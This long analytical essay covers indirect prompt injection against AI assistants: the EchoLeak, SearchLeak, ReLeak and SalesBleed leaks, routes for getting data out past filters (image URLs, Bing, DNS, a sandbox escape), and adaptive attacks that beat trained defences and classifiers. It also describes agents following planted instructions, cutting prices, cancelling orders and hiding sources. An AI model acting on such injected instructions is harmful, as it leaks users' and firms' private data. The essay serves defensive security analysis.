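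A bank has specialists who can do this. Mick McNeil, chief executive of the vendor Deliverance AI, said no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the banks remain accountable. A small building firm is unlikely to have such specialists, so it depends on its software's default settings. But Microsoft's email quarantine is on by default only for customers with certain enterprise subscriptions.

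### Attacks on identical copies

Fraud against people is also limited by the differences between them. Suppose a thousand firms each employ a clerk, and any one fraudulent email fools about one clerk in a hundred. A thief who sends it to all of them gets data from about ten firms. Now suppose the firms all use the same AI assistant, which obeys one such email in a hundred. The thief can test emails on a private copy until one works, then send that one to every firm. In the worst case, it works on nearly all of them.

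OpenAI showed with GPT-Red that this kind of rehearsal is possible. After letting GPT-Red practise on a close simulation, OpenAI set it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. The finished attack made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found with their forged emails that an attack can even transfer between different models.

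Real assistants are less uniform than the example suggests, because each has a different user, request and context window. OpenAI describes an attack from 2025 that worked half the time in testing when the user made one particular request. An attacker with thousands of targets doesn't need a higher success rate than that. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, similarly argues that a failure rate that seems small in a test adds up over thousands of sessions a day.

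Identical copies also help the defender. Once OpenAI had retrained the Atlas agent, it could protect every user with one update, whereas a firm that discovers a new scam has to warn its staff and rely on them to remember. An update can't recover data that has already leaked, so the outcome depends on whether the defender or an attacker finds the attack first, which is why OpenAI uses so much computing power to search for attacks.

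### Risk in other widely used systems

Defenders of this approach can reply that people rely on a lot of software that is never completely secure. Microsoft compares its measures for limiting prompt injection to the no-execute bit and similar protections against memory errors. Programmers still make such errors, but companies keep using the programs because the protections make most of the errors hard to exploit.

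This view is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect security, but it doesn't establish that the present risk is low enough. A programmer who finds a memory error can usually correct it, while retraining a model only makes it less likely to follow the next injected instruction. The size of the possible loss also matters. A refund limit caps what a dishonest customer can take from a shop, but one leaked payroll file exposes every employee's data.

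Many websites had come to depend on SQL before most of them had dealt with SQL injection, and it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks to produce safer defaults. David C warns that companies are now building AI into most of their applications in the same way, and that a similar wave of breaches may follow.

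## Whether leaks in real products share one cause

David C's warning is based on the assumption that leaks from AI products share a cause, as SQL injection break-ins did. The leaks that researchers have published provide a way to check this. If they all come from a flaw in the model, new leaks should keep starting the same way, however many the vendors fix. If they are ordinary bugs, each should have its own fault, and fixing that fault should stop the leak.

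Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, is the best product for this test because two groups of researchers have broken it several times and Microsoft has fixed it each time.

### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, files, shared sites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the context window. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so an outsider can add text to the material Copilot searches.

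In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, announced that it had used this route to extract private data with a single email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The employee did not have to open the email. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with her own documents, and the model followed the planted instructions. It put sensitive information from the context window into the address of an image in its answer. When her browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the sensitive information, to the attacker.

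Microsoft had four protections in place. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but this email read like instructions to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some link formats. A content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, left out the attacker's site but included a Microsoft service that fetches other web addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's site. Copilot also normally names the documents behind its answers, but the planted instructions stopped it from naming the email.

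The gaps in the link filter and in the list of sites are ordinary programming faults. Closing either one would have stopped this version of the attack, whatever the model did. The other two failures come from how models handle language. Ravia thinks they will be much harder to fix because the inputs have no fixed structure for software to check.

Ravia calls the central step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. The hope is that a narrower name will lead to a narrower defence. Similarly, engineers who studied one kind of buffer overflow, the stack overflow, developed the stack canary. This is a known value in memory that an overflow will overwrite, which lets the program detect the damage. But an honest email from outside, such as Ruth's request for the payroll file, can also make the model use inside data.

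Microsoft classified EchoLeak as "AI command injection" and fixed it without customers having to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The vulnerability scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Ravia believes no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented it.

### The leak through Bing

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), published in June 2026 by the data security firm Varonis, describes a leak that began differently, with a link to Microsoft's real website that contained the attacker's instructions as search text. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot's search page ran the text as a request with no further action from her. Copilot then searched her mailbox and put what it found, such as the title of a message containing a security code, into the address of an image.

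Two further faults let the data out. Microsoft's software converted Copilot's answers to plain text, which would have made the image harmless, but it did so only after each answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The image address pointed to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of approved sites. Bing's image search fetches and analyses pictures from addresses that people give it, and its request passed the data to the attacker.

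Both kinds of fault are familiar from ordinary websites. The remaining fault, a search page that ran text from a link, is more conventional than Taler's name for it, the "AI-native piece" of the attack, suggests. It resembles cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link or page makes a logged-in visitor's browser do something she didn't choose to do. In EchoLeak, the model treated an outsider's text as the user's, but in SearchLeak, Microsoft's own software made that mistake before the model received anything, by putting the link's text where the employee's request belonged. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have followed that text.

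Varonis had already used the same kind of link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the technique still worked in the business product, which is supposed to have extra protection. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another Varonis attack, CoSnitch, which both used malicious links and tampered with Copilot's stored memory.

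Bing's part in the leak also had a precedent in EchoLeak, which had shown that attackers can send data out through an approved site if that site fetches other addresses on request. The list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing, so checking every site on it for this behaviour might have revealed the route a year before Varonis found it.

Taler writes that Microsoft gave SearchLeak its highest severity rating, critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft's numerical score was only 6.5 out of 10 because the employee had to click a link. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, on the basis that the attack needed no action by the user. Scores that vary this much for one flaw are a poor way to compare different leaks.

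### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team had been renamed Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year later.

All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did. An outsider sends an email, an employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it. Microsoft's defences against injection blocked none of the three, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacks differ in how the data leaves.

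One used an image address and Bing, much as SearchLeak had. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that this attack needed no clicks, while SearchLeak needed at least one. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, weeks after Varonis announced that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. The June fix may have dealt with the search page or the late conversion to plain text. Either change would have stopped Varonis's attack but left Bing available to an attacker with another way in.

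Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The planted instructions made Copilot save a file containing a link, with private data in the link's address. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the stored file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data arrived one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, without anyone opening the file, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

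The most direct attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out. Cato's researchers got past this restriction, and a program sent the data straight to an outside server. The flaw's severity score later rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6.

Microsoft repaired the sandbox on September 17, four to seven weeks after hearing about the flaw. The other two repairs took about 12 to 16 weeks. Microsoft changed the handling of generated files on November 11 and closed the route through Bing on November 15.

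### Salesforce's agents

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers and sales, and its Agentforce AI agents work with those records. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes SalesBleed, an attack by the security firm Zenity. Salesforce can turn each enquiry form completed on a company's public website into a record, and an outsider could plant instructions in the form. When an agent later processed the record during normal business, it followed the instructions and looked up other records, including customers' names and deal sizes.

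Salesforce had a filter to keep an agent's output from sending data to unapproved sites. Zenity got around it using the domain name system, which computers query to find a website's numerical address. The name being looked up can contain data, and whoever runs the site's name server receives that name even if nobody visits the site. Zenity reported the problem to Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the filter on August 18.

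Zenity argues that the risk is not specific to Agentforce, and the three conditions it names nearly match Willison's lethal trifecta. Leaks from Rovo, the assistant made by the software company Atlassian, also became public in August 2026.

| Leak | Untrusted text | Data within reach | Way out | Vendor's change | Part changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Mail, files and chats that Copilot had retrieved | Image, through a Microsoft service | Patch on Microsoft's side | Unclear |
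| SearchLeak | Text in a link | Mail, calendar and files | Image, through Bing | Patch on Microsoft's side | Unclear |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Whatever the user could open | Image, through Bing | Closed the route | Surrounding software |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Whatever the user could open | Link in a saved file | Closed the route | Surrounding software |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Whatever the user could open | Program with network access | Repaired the sandbox | Surrounding software |
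| SalesBleed | Public web form | Customer and sales records | Domain name query | Repaired the link filter | Surrounding software |

Neither Ravia nor Taler explains which part of Copilot Microsoft changed, but the dates of the ReLeak repairs suggest that the September change did not stop the model from following planted instructions. If it had, the other two attacks would have failed as well, and Microsoft would not have needed two more repairs in November.

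### Which single change would have stopped each leak

Since a leak needs all four stages, more than one change would have prevented each of these leaks. The smallest change was usually at the stage where data leaves the system. A sandbox that worked as documented would have stopped the code attack, and a background service that did not follow links in generated files would have stopped the file attack. A more complete filter would have stopped SalesBleed. A change at any of three points would have stopped SearchLeak, and Taler writes that "each link in the chain is necessary".

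Each of these small repairs stops only one leak. Fixing the sandbox, for example, would not have stopped the other five. A broader rule would be never to load an image from an address the model has written. That would have prevented SearchLeak, the ReLeak image attack and the zero-click version of EchoLeak, but not the simpler version of EchoLeak, in which the employee clicks a link.

A model that never followed instructions in retrieved text would have prevented five of the six leaks. The exception is SearchLeak, where the attacker's text arrived as the user's request. Keeping outsiders' text and private data in separate sessions would have prevented the same five, and SearchLeak too if Microsoft had treated text from a link as an outsider's text. This change in system design could therefore have prevented at least as many leaks as a perfect model, and vendors can build it now, whereas they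 can't yet build a perfect model.

A runtime monitor could try to enforce that separation within a session, as CaMeL and FIDES do, but its designers would have to know every action that can send data. In the ReLeak image and file attacks, Copilot only displayed an answer to the employee and saved a file in her organisation's storage. A policy that checked only whether the recipient was allowed to read the data would have permitted both actions, because the apparent recipient was the employee. The data left afterwards, when her browser or a Microsoft server followed a web address. To prevent this, the monitor would have to treat any web address in the model's output as a possible message to the site's owner.

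### One flaw or several bugs

The argument for a single recurring flaw rests mainly on what happened between EchoLeak and ReLeak. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and changed Copilot's defences, but Antipov writes that Copilot could still take instructions from untrusted sources as part of its task. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Meanwhile, new features had given Copilot new ways to leak data, such as through the files it could now generate and the programs it could now run. If a vendor keeps adding features that create new ways to leak data, it may never finish blocking them one at a time.

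The argument that ordinary bugs caused the leaks is that Microsoft stopped each attack by correcting a fault that an engineer could identify. A sandbox with a hidden route to the network is faulty whether or not a language model uses it. Copilot also resisted some of the attacks, since Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. If these channels had been secure, the attacks it failed to resist would have leaked nothing through them.

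However, some of these became faults only because of the model. A service that follows a link in a stored document is harmless when an employee wrote the document, since she has no reason to put the firm's secrets into a link to a stranger's website. Once a stranger can influence the document through Copilot, the same service can leak those secrets. An engineer reviewing the service before Copilot existed might reasonably have approved it. Taler similarly says of SearchLeak that AI creates new paths to old bugs that attackers could not previously exploit.

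The two readings are compatible, as they are for buffer overflows. A programmer can fix each overflow without removing the common cause, which is that some programming languages let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. Similarly, Microsoft's fixes for ReLeak closed three routes by which data could leave, but the model may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

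These leaks also share faults outside the model. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ReLeak image attack all depended on an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. This weakness is in ordinary software, and Microsoft could have checked every approved service for it after EchoLeak. Taler now recommends that other companies do so. Another fault recurred in Reprompt and SearchLeak, where links ran as requests. Some of the repetition in Copilot's record is therefore evidence about how thoroughly Microsoft followed up each report rather than about language models.

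EchoLeak and ReLeak also begin the same way partly because Cato's researchers set out to build on their earlier attack. Their success shows that the weakness was still there, but not what share of all possible Copilot leaks begin this way or how often an attacker's email would work.

### Leaks that need no injection

Other faults in AI products do not come from the model's confusion about instructions. One, in Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome, became public in July 2026. The extension did not check whether a click came from a person or a script. Browsers mark the difference, so software that treats a click as the user's decision has to check the mark. This is an ordinary software bug, and once a programmer has added the check, an attacker cannot get past it by rewording anything.

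Copilot has also had conventional security flaws. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record of a June 2026 flaw in which an important function did not check who was using it, so someone without an account could obtain information over the network. The flaw scored 9.8, higher than EchoLeak or any published score for ReLeak. An AI product is also a large web application, so some of its worst leaks may have nothing to do with AI.

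In these cases, fixing the fault removes the whole problem: an extension that does not check clicks only needs the check added. The reported repairs for ReLeak and SalesBleed made it harder for data to leave after the model had already followed an attacker's instructions, but they did not remove the underlying cause.

### The firms that report leaks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Ravia ends the article by recommending Aim's guardrails, saying they could protect "all AI agents". Cato sells security for AI applications and agents, Zenity for AI agents, and Varonis for data. These firms benefit when customers believe that a leak is severe, that it reflects a general weakness and that the product maker's defences are inadequate.

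Their specific findings are still credible, because Microsoft and Salesforce accepted the reports and fixed the faults. The fixes do not confirm the broader claims, such as Ravia's that EchoLeak comes from general design flaws in other assistants, or Zenity's that any agent with certain features has the same ingredients. Support for those claims has to come from how those systems work and from attacks on other products.

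The vendors have the opposite incentive, to present each leak as an isolated fault that they have already fixed, and they publish much less detail. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory on another 2026 leak, tells customers that they need not do anything. This means that the change happens on Microsoft's servers, where outside researchers cannot compare the software before and after and can only attack it again. Two of the three ReLeak flaws had no full entry in the public register of vulnerabilities when Cato announced them.

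### Evidence of criminal use

The published accounts of these six leaks describe demonstrations by researchers, and none identifies a victim. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in a real attack, and Ravia reports that the company said no customers were affected. When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks using ReLeak. Poireault's report on SalesBleed mentions no thefts, and Taler describes only what an attacker could have done with SearchLeak.

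Lists of incidents can include researchers' demonstrations alongside crimes. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Its AI-generated summary states that the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal emails and authentication codes. The flaw did make this possible, but a reader could easily take the summary for a report of a crime. Anyone who counts such entries to measure criminal use will overestimate it.

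The lack of known victims is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a theft. With EchoLeak, the employee received an answer that did not mention the malicious email. With the ReLeak file attack, the data left from Microsoft's servers after the conversation had ended, so the customer's own network equipment had nothing to record. In Reprompt, the attacker's server supplied further instructions after the first click. The Cloud Security Alliance, which republished Varonis's account, notes that the original link did not reveal what data the attacker was taking, and that security software on the user's computer could not detect the theft.

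Microsoft can investigate better than its customers can, because Copilot's searches and Bing's requests pass through its own systems. Its statement about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than a researcher's report that they have heard of no victims. But the statement covers only one flaw, and it is reliable only if Microsoft kept the right records and could recognise the attack in them.

The record is consistent with criminals having ignored these leaks, perhaps because ordinary phishing was easier, or with a small number of undetected thefts. It does not suggest that the attacks were impractical, since the researchers made them work on products that companies were using. SearchLeak and the ReLeak attacks worked even though Microsoft had known about EchoLeak for at least a year.

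## How often attacks succeed against trained models and filters

The attacks on Copilot proved that one email can be enough to steal data, but not how many emails a thief would usually need to send. If almost every attempt failed, the weakness might hardly matter in practice, even though nobody could prove it was absent. Developers have tried to make attacks fail that often by training the model to ignore instructions in outside text and by screening the text before the model reads it. Researchers usually judge both defenses by the attack success rate, which depends heavily on which attacks they try.

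### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines labels with training. Ordinary software puts the user's request and the outside text in separate sections between reserved markers, and deletes anything in the outside text that imitates a marker. The model is then trained on examples in which the outside text sometimes contains a planted instruction, but the correct answer always responds only to the user's request.

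SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping group, trains the model on a pair of answers for each such example. If the example were Ines's inbox, the preferred answer would summarise the stranger's email and the rejected answer would follow the instructions in it. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. Meta SecAlign is a later version for agents.

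Both methods train a model to ignore a limited number of planted instructions, in the hope that it will ignore others too. This does not always work. A model trained with SecAlign sent unauthorised replies to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's ambiguous emails.

### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier scores each piece of outside text for how much it resembles an attack, and the harness withholds anything that scores above a threshold. Most injection classifiers are small models adapted from BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and trained on a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks. They are easy to add to an existing assistant because the assistant's own model does not have to change.

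Choosing the classifier's threshold is difficult. Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. Out of 10,000 emails, it will withhold about 100 honest ones and, most likely, the one attack. About 99% of the withheld mail is harmless, so Ines will soon stop checking it carefully. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but withhold more real enquiries.

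### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed some text, the researchers tested it on the defended system, and a score for how close the text came to succeeding guided the next proposal. In one version, a language model wrote the proposals and was trained on the scores with reinforcement learning. In another, a language model suggested changes to the most successful texts so far. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

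Trained models did badly. Against Meta SecAlign, 2% of the fixed attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The adaptive search raised this to 96%. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case, but they only had to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of the right answer, which is much easier than stealing data. Most of the successful texts imitated the developer's standing instructions, exploiting the same confusion about who is speaking that Ye and colleagues found.

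Defences that rely on wording in the prompt did no better. Spotlighting marks outside text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Three of the four classifiers, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the texts that passed looked like ordinary office rules, so a classifier could hardly have flagged them without also flagging a lot of legitimate mail. The attacker saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that a stranger emailing Ines would probably lack.

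Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew MELON's design and 76% of the time when it knew nothing about MELON, so secrecy would have helped a little, but not nearly enough.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they tested each one on the tasks its designers had chosen. They also deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Their results show that a determined attacker could break these defences, but give little indication of the resources needed. They still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, since classifiers stop unsophisticated attacks.

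### Why fixed tests had overstated protection

A fixed test contains attacks that someone has already written, usually because they worked on an earlier model. If a test has 1,000 attacks and a new defence blocks 990 of them, the reported attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker has no reason to pick from the list at random. They can find one of the ten attacks that work and use it every time, or write a new one, so their success rate may be much higher than 1%.

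Training a defence on attacks like those in the test makes the problem worse. The defence learns features that those attacks happen to share, such as stock phrases, which an attacker can leave out. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers, which they trained on a fixed set of distorted images. The classifiers failed as soon as someone computed new distortions. Generating new attacks throughout training did give meaningful protection, but only against the kind of attack used. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red follows the same principle, so the failure of StruQ and Meta SecAlign does not show that all training must fail.

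Some later studies let the attacker adapt. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it against an attacker that has a description of it and 200 attempts at each case. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against an attacker that needs only a small number of queries. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an assistant running GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The rate in the earlier study was 71%, but the attackers were different, so the lower figure isn't evidence that PIGuard has improved.

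*AutoDojo* also reports that attacks worked considerably more often when the user's request was vague. No fixed plan can protect a vague request such as "Deal with whatever has come in this morning". Some defences remained effective, especially those that applied system design principles.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that kept changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they held, the first two within ten rounds. One defence, ordinary software that checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

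Adaptive tests are still rare for agents that browse the web. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the existing tests limited in scope. In its own tests, the attacker can change pop-ups and pages and gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent.

### The Framing Gap

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, studied how much an attack's wording matters when its effect stays the same. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret that it was instructed to send only to one trusted address. The attacker controlled only the page. They counted a trial as a success if the agent kept the secret when reading a clean version of the page, but sent it to another address or revealed it in its reply when reading the attacker's version.

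The first tests used ten kinds of overt attack, each tried 20 times. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, resisted all 200 attempts. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked the secret in 10.0% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%. From these results alone, a developer could reasonably conclude that better models were solving the problem.

Rahman and Kim then rewrote one of the attacks to make handing over the secret look like a routine technical part of the task, or to make the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40.0% of trials of the rewritten attack, including all 20 trials for each of two wordings. The rate also rose sharply for four of the other five models, but barely changed for Mistral 7B, which had already leaked the secret in 26.0% of trials with the overt attacks.

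Rahman and Kim removed GPT-4o's confidentiality rule to test whether the reworded attacks had succeeded by getting the model to disregard it. Without the rule, the overt attacks still failed every time, and the reworded ones succeeded in 38.1% of trials, compared with 31.9% in a matching run with the rule. This difference is small, given that two runs of the same test had produced 31.9% and 40.0%, so the rule had very little effect. The reworded attacks succeeded more often than the overt ones because they looked like part of GPT-4o's job rather than out of place.

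They also estimated how much effort an attacker would need. They wrote five paraphrases of one of the two most successful attacks and found that some always worked and some never did, with an average success rate of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five would have about a 96% chance of including one that worked. But thirteen attacks they wrote from scratch around new ideas failed in all 130 trials, so the 96% applies only to someone who already has a working attack and rewords it. The exact figure is also unreliable because it is based on only five paraphrases. The finding matters because working attacks can spread, and each new copy is then easy to reword.

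### Which defences held against reworded attacks

Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could call tools. The reworded attacks succeeded in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the same model without SecAlign. Differences between runs could explain that gap, so it does not show that SecAlign made the model more vulnerable, but there was no sign that it helped. SecAlign blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, which rules out a simple installation mistake. Its designers had trained it to resist injections while answering questions about text, and that resistance did not carry over to guarding a secret while using tools.

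Other results were more encouraging. A separate model used only to detect instructions to disclose a secret flagged all 80 reworded pages and none of the clean ones. However, its prompt described the kind of attack it would face, and nobody adapted the attack to evade it. A confidentiality rule that forbade sending the secret "in any form" reduced leaks to zero. Removing that phrase but keeping the list of forbidden actions raised the leak rate to 48.8%.

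The researchers also tried a filter that looked for the secret in outgoing messages. It stopped the undisguised secret, but when they had the model disguise the secret before sending it, half of the trials leaked. An improved filter recognised those disguises but missed a new disguise in every trial. This is a reason for caution about the output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, because such a filter works only if it can recognise the secret in whatever form the model writes it.

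Two defences did not depend on recognising attacks. One was a destination allow-list, which let the agent send data only to a fixed set of addresses. The attacks could not succeed because the attacker's address was not on the list. The other defence separated a planner from a reader, as in the dual-model pattern, and kept the secret from the reader.

None of the 80 reworded attacks got past this split. For the overt attacks, Rahman and Kim report no leaks in 100 trials in one place and mention a single slip by the planner in another. They say these zeros follow mostly from the design, so the tests show that the software worked as intended rather than revealing something new about models. The agent also made only one decision in each trial. A longer task would give an attacker more opportunities, including the chance to extract the secret in several pieces.

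### Tests on ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim also tried the same reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product and got no leaks in 48 valid attempts, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%. The product may have used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions, and an outsider cannot tell which of these stopped the attacks.

In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) asked a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3 to summarise a web page containing an injection, and measured how often the injection redirected it to the attacker's task. An older technique worked in 4 of 136 attempts (about 3%), while a new one they developed worked in 121 of 168 (about 72%). In a separate demonstration on ChatGPT 5.2, a made-up birthday reached the researchers' server.

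The attacker had to predict roughly what the user would ask, which is easy for "summarise this page" and harder for most other requests. Even so, anyone who tested ChatGPT 5.3 with only the older technique would have reported a 3% success rate, although another short text could redirect the system most of the time.

### Automated attacks on a stronger model

Those tests used pages that people had written, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured what a program could do without a human expert. The study combined 20 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 80 pairs, in settings such as email and banking. An attack succeeded only if the forbidden action happened, for example if the simulated mailbox contained the attacker's message.

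The most effective method used one language model to write injections and another to grade them, and kept the most promising ones for the next round. It succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but 4.7% of the time against GPT-5. Injections developed with a more mathematical method on small open models worked less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. This helps defenders, since an attacker may need repeated access to the target model itself, though attackers can often get that access to a commercial assistant by opening an account.

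The success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's model. When GPT-5 mini wrote the injections, the same method succeeded against GPT-5 only 0.4% of the time. The rate was almost twelve times as high against the same target when GPT-5 wrote them. A success rate measured today may therefore be too low next year, when attackers have better models, even if the assistant stays the same. GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.1 also suggests this.

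### Current models

The newest models do better, but how much better depends on the test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 figure for GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robustness against indirect injection, a failure rate of 2.87%. For instructions entered directly, the failure rate was 0.01%.

In a June 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside security firm. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same system card gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks against Mythos 5 on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

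*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, compares more recent models. It adds attacks modelled on ones the company has found in the real world to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Software then checks whether each attack achieved its goal, such as stealing data, installing ransomware or changing a system without permission. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2.

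The margins of error, about two to four percentage points, are small enough to distinguish Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Fable 5.2 but not GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2. The leaderboard is marked "k=5", which probably means five attempts at each case. If a case counted as a failure when any of the five attempts succeeded, a 10.0% failure rate corresponds to only about 2% per attempt.

The same benchmark shows how much training can reduce failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 33.3% of cases, more than four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.5 failed in 91.4%, and its successor Grok 4.7 in 33.3%. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon.

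However, GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.3% in PromptArmor's benchmark is almost nine times the 3.77% average failure rate that TechRepublic reported from OpenAI's own tests of the model. Both figures could be correct. OpenAI had trained the model against its own attacks, while PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark achieves the highest success rates on leading models. OpenAI also has a reason to choose easy tests, and PromptArmor to choose hard ones.

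The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported that, according to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

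| Test | Target | Attacker and attempts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Kim | GPT-4o | Hand-written pages, 20 trials each | Secret sent to an untrusted address or revealed in the reply | 0% overt, 40.0% reworded |
| Yang and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.3 | Hand-written page, 168 trials | Chatbot redirected to the attacker's task | 72% |
| Hofer and colleagues | GPT-5 | Automated search run four times, each result tried six times | Forbidden action carried out | 4.7% of trials |
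| VentureBeat, from Anthropic's system card | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Up to 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | At least one attempt got through | 17.8% after one, 78.6% after 200 |
| PromptArmor | Claude Fable 5.2 | Attacks modelled on real ones, k=5 | Attacker's goal reached in an office task | 10.0% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacker, the task and the definition of success differ between them. A fair comparison would change only one of these at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method for doing this, drawn from a study of 14 models.

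### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the calculation that turned a 1% success rate into a 63% chance of a leak over a hundred emails. It can also be turned round to find how many attempts give the attacker an even chance:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

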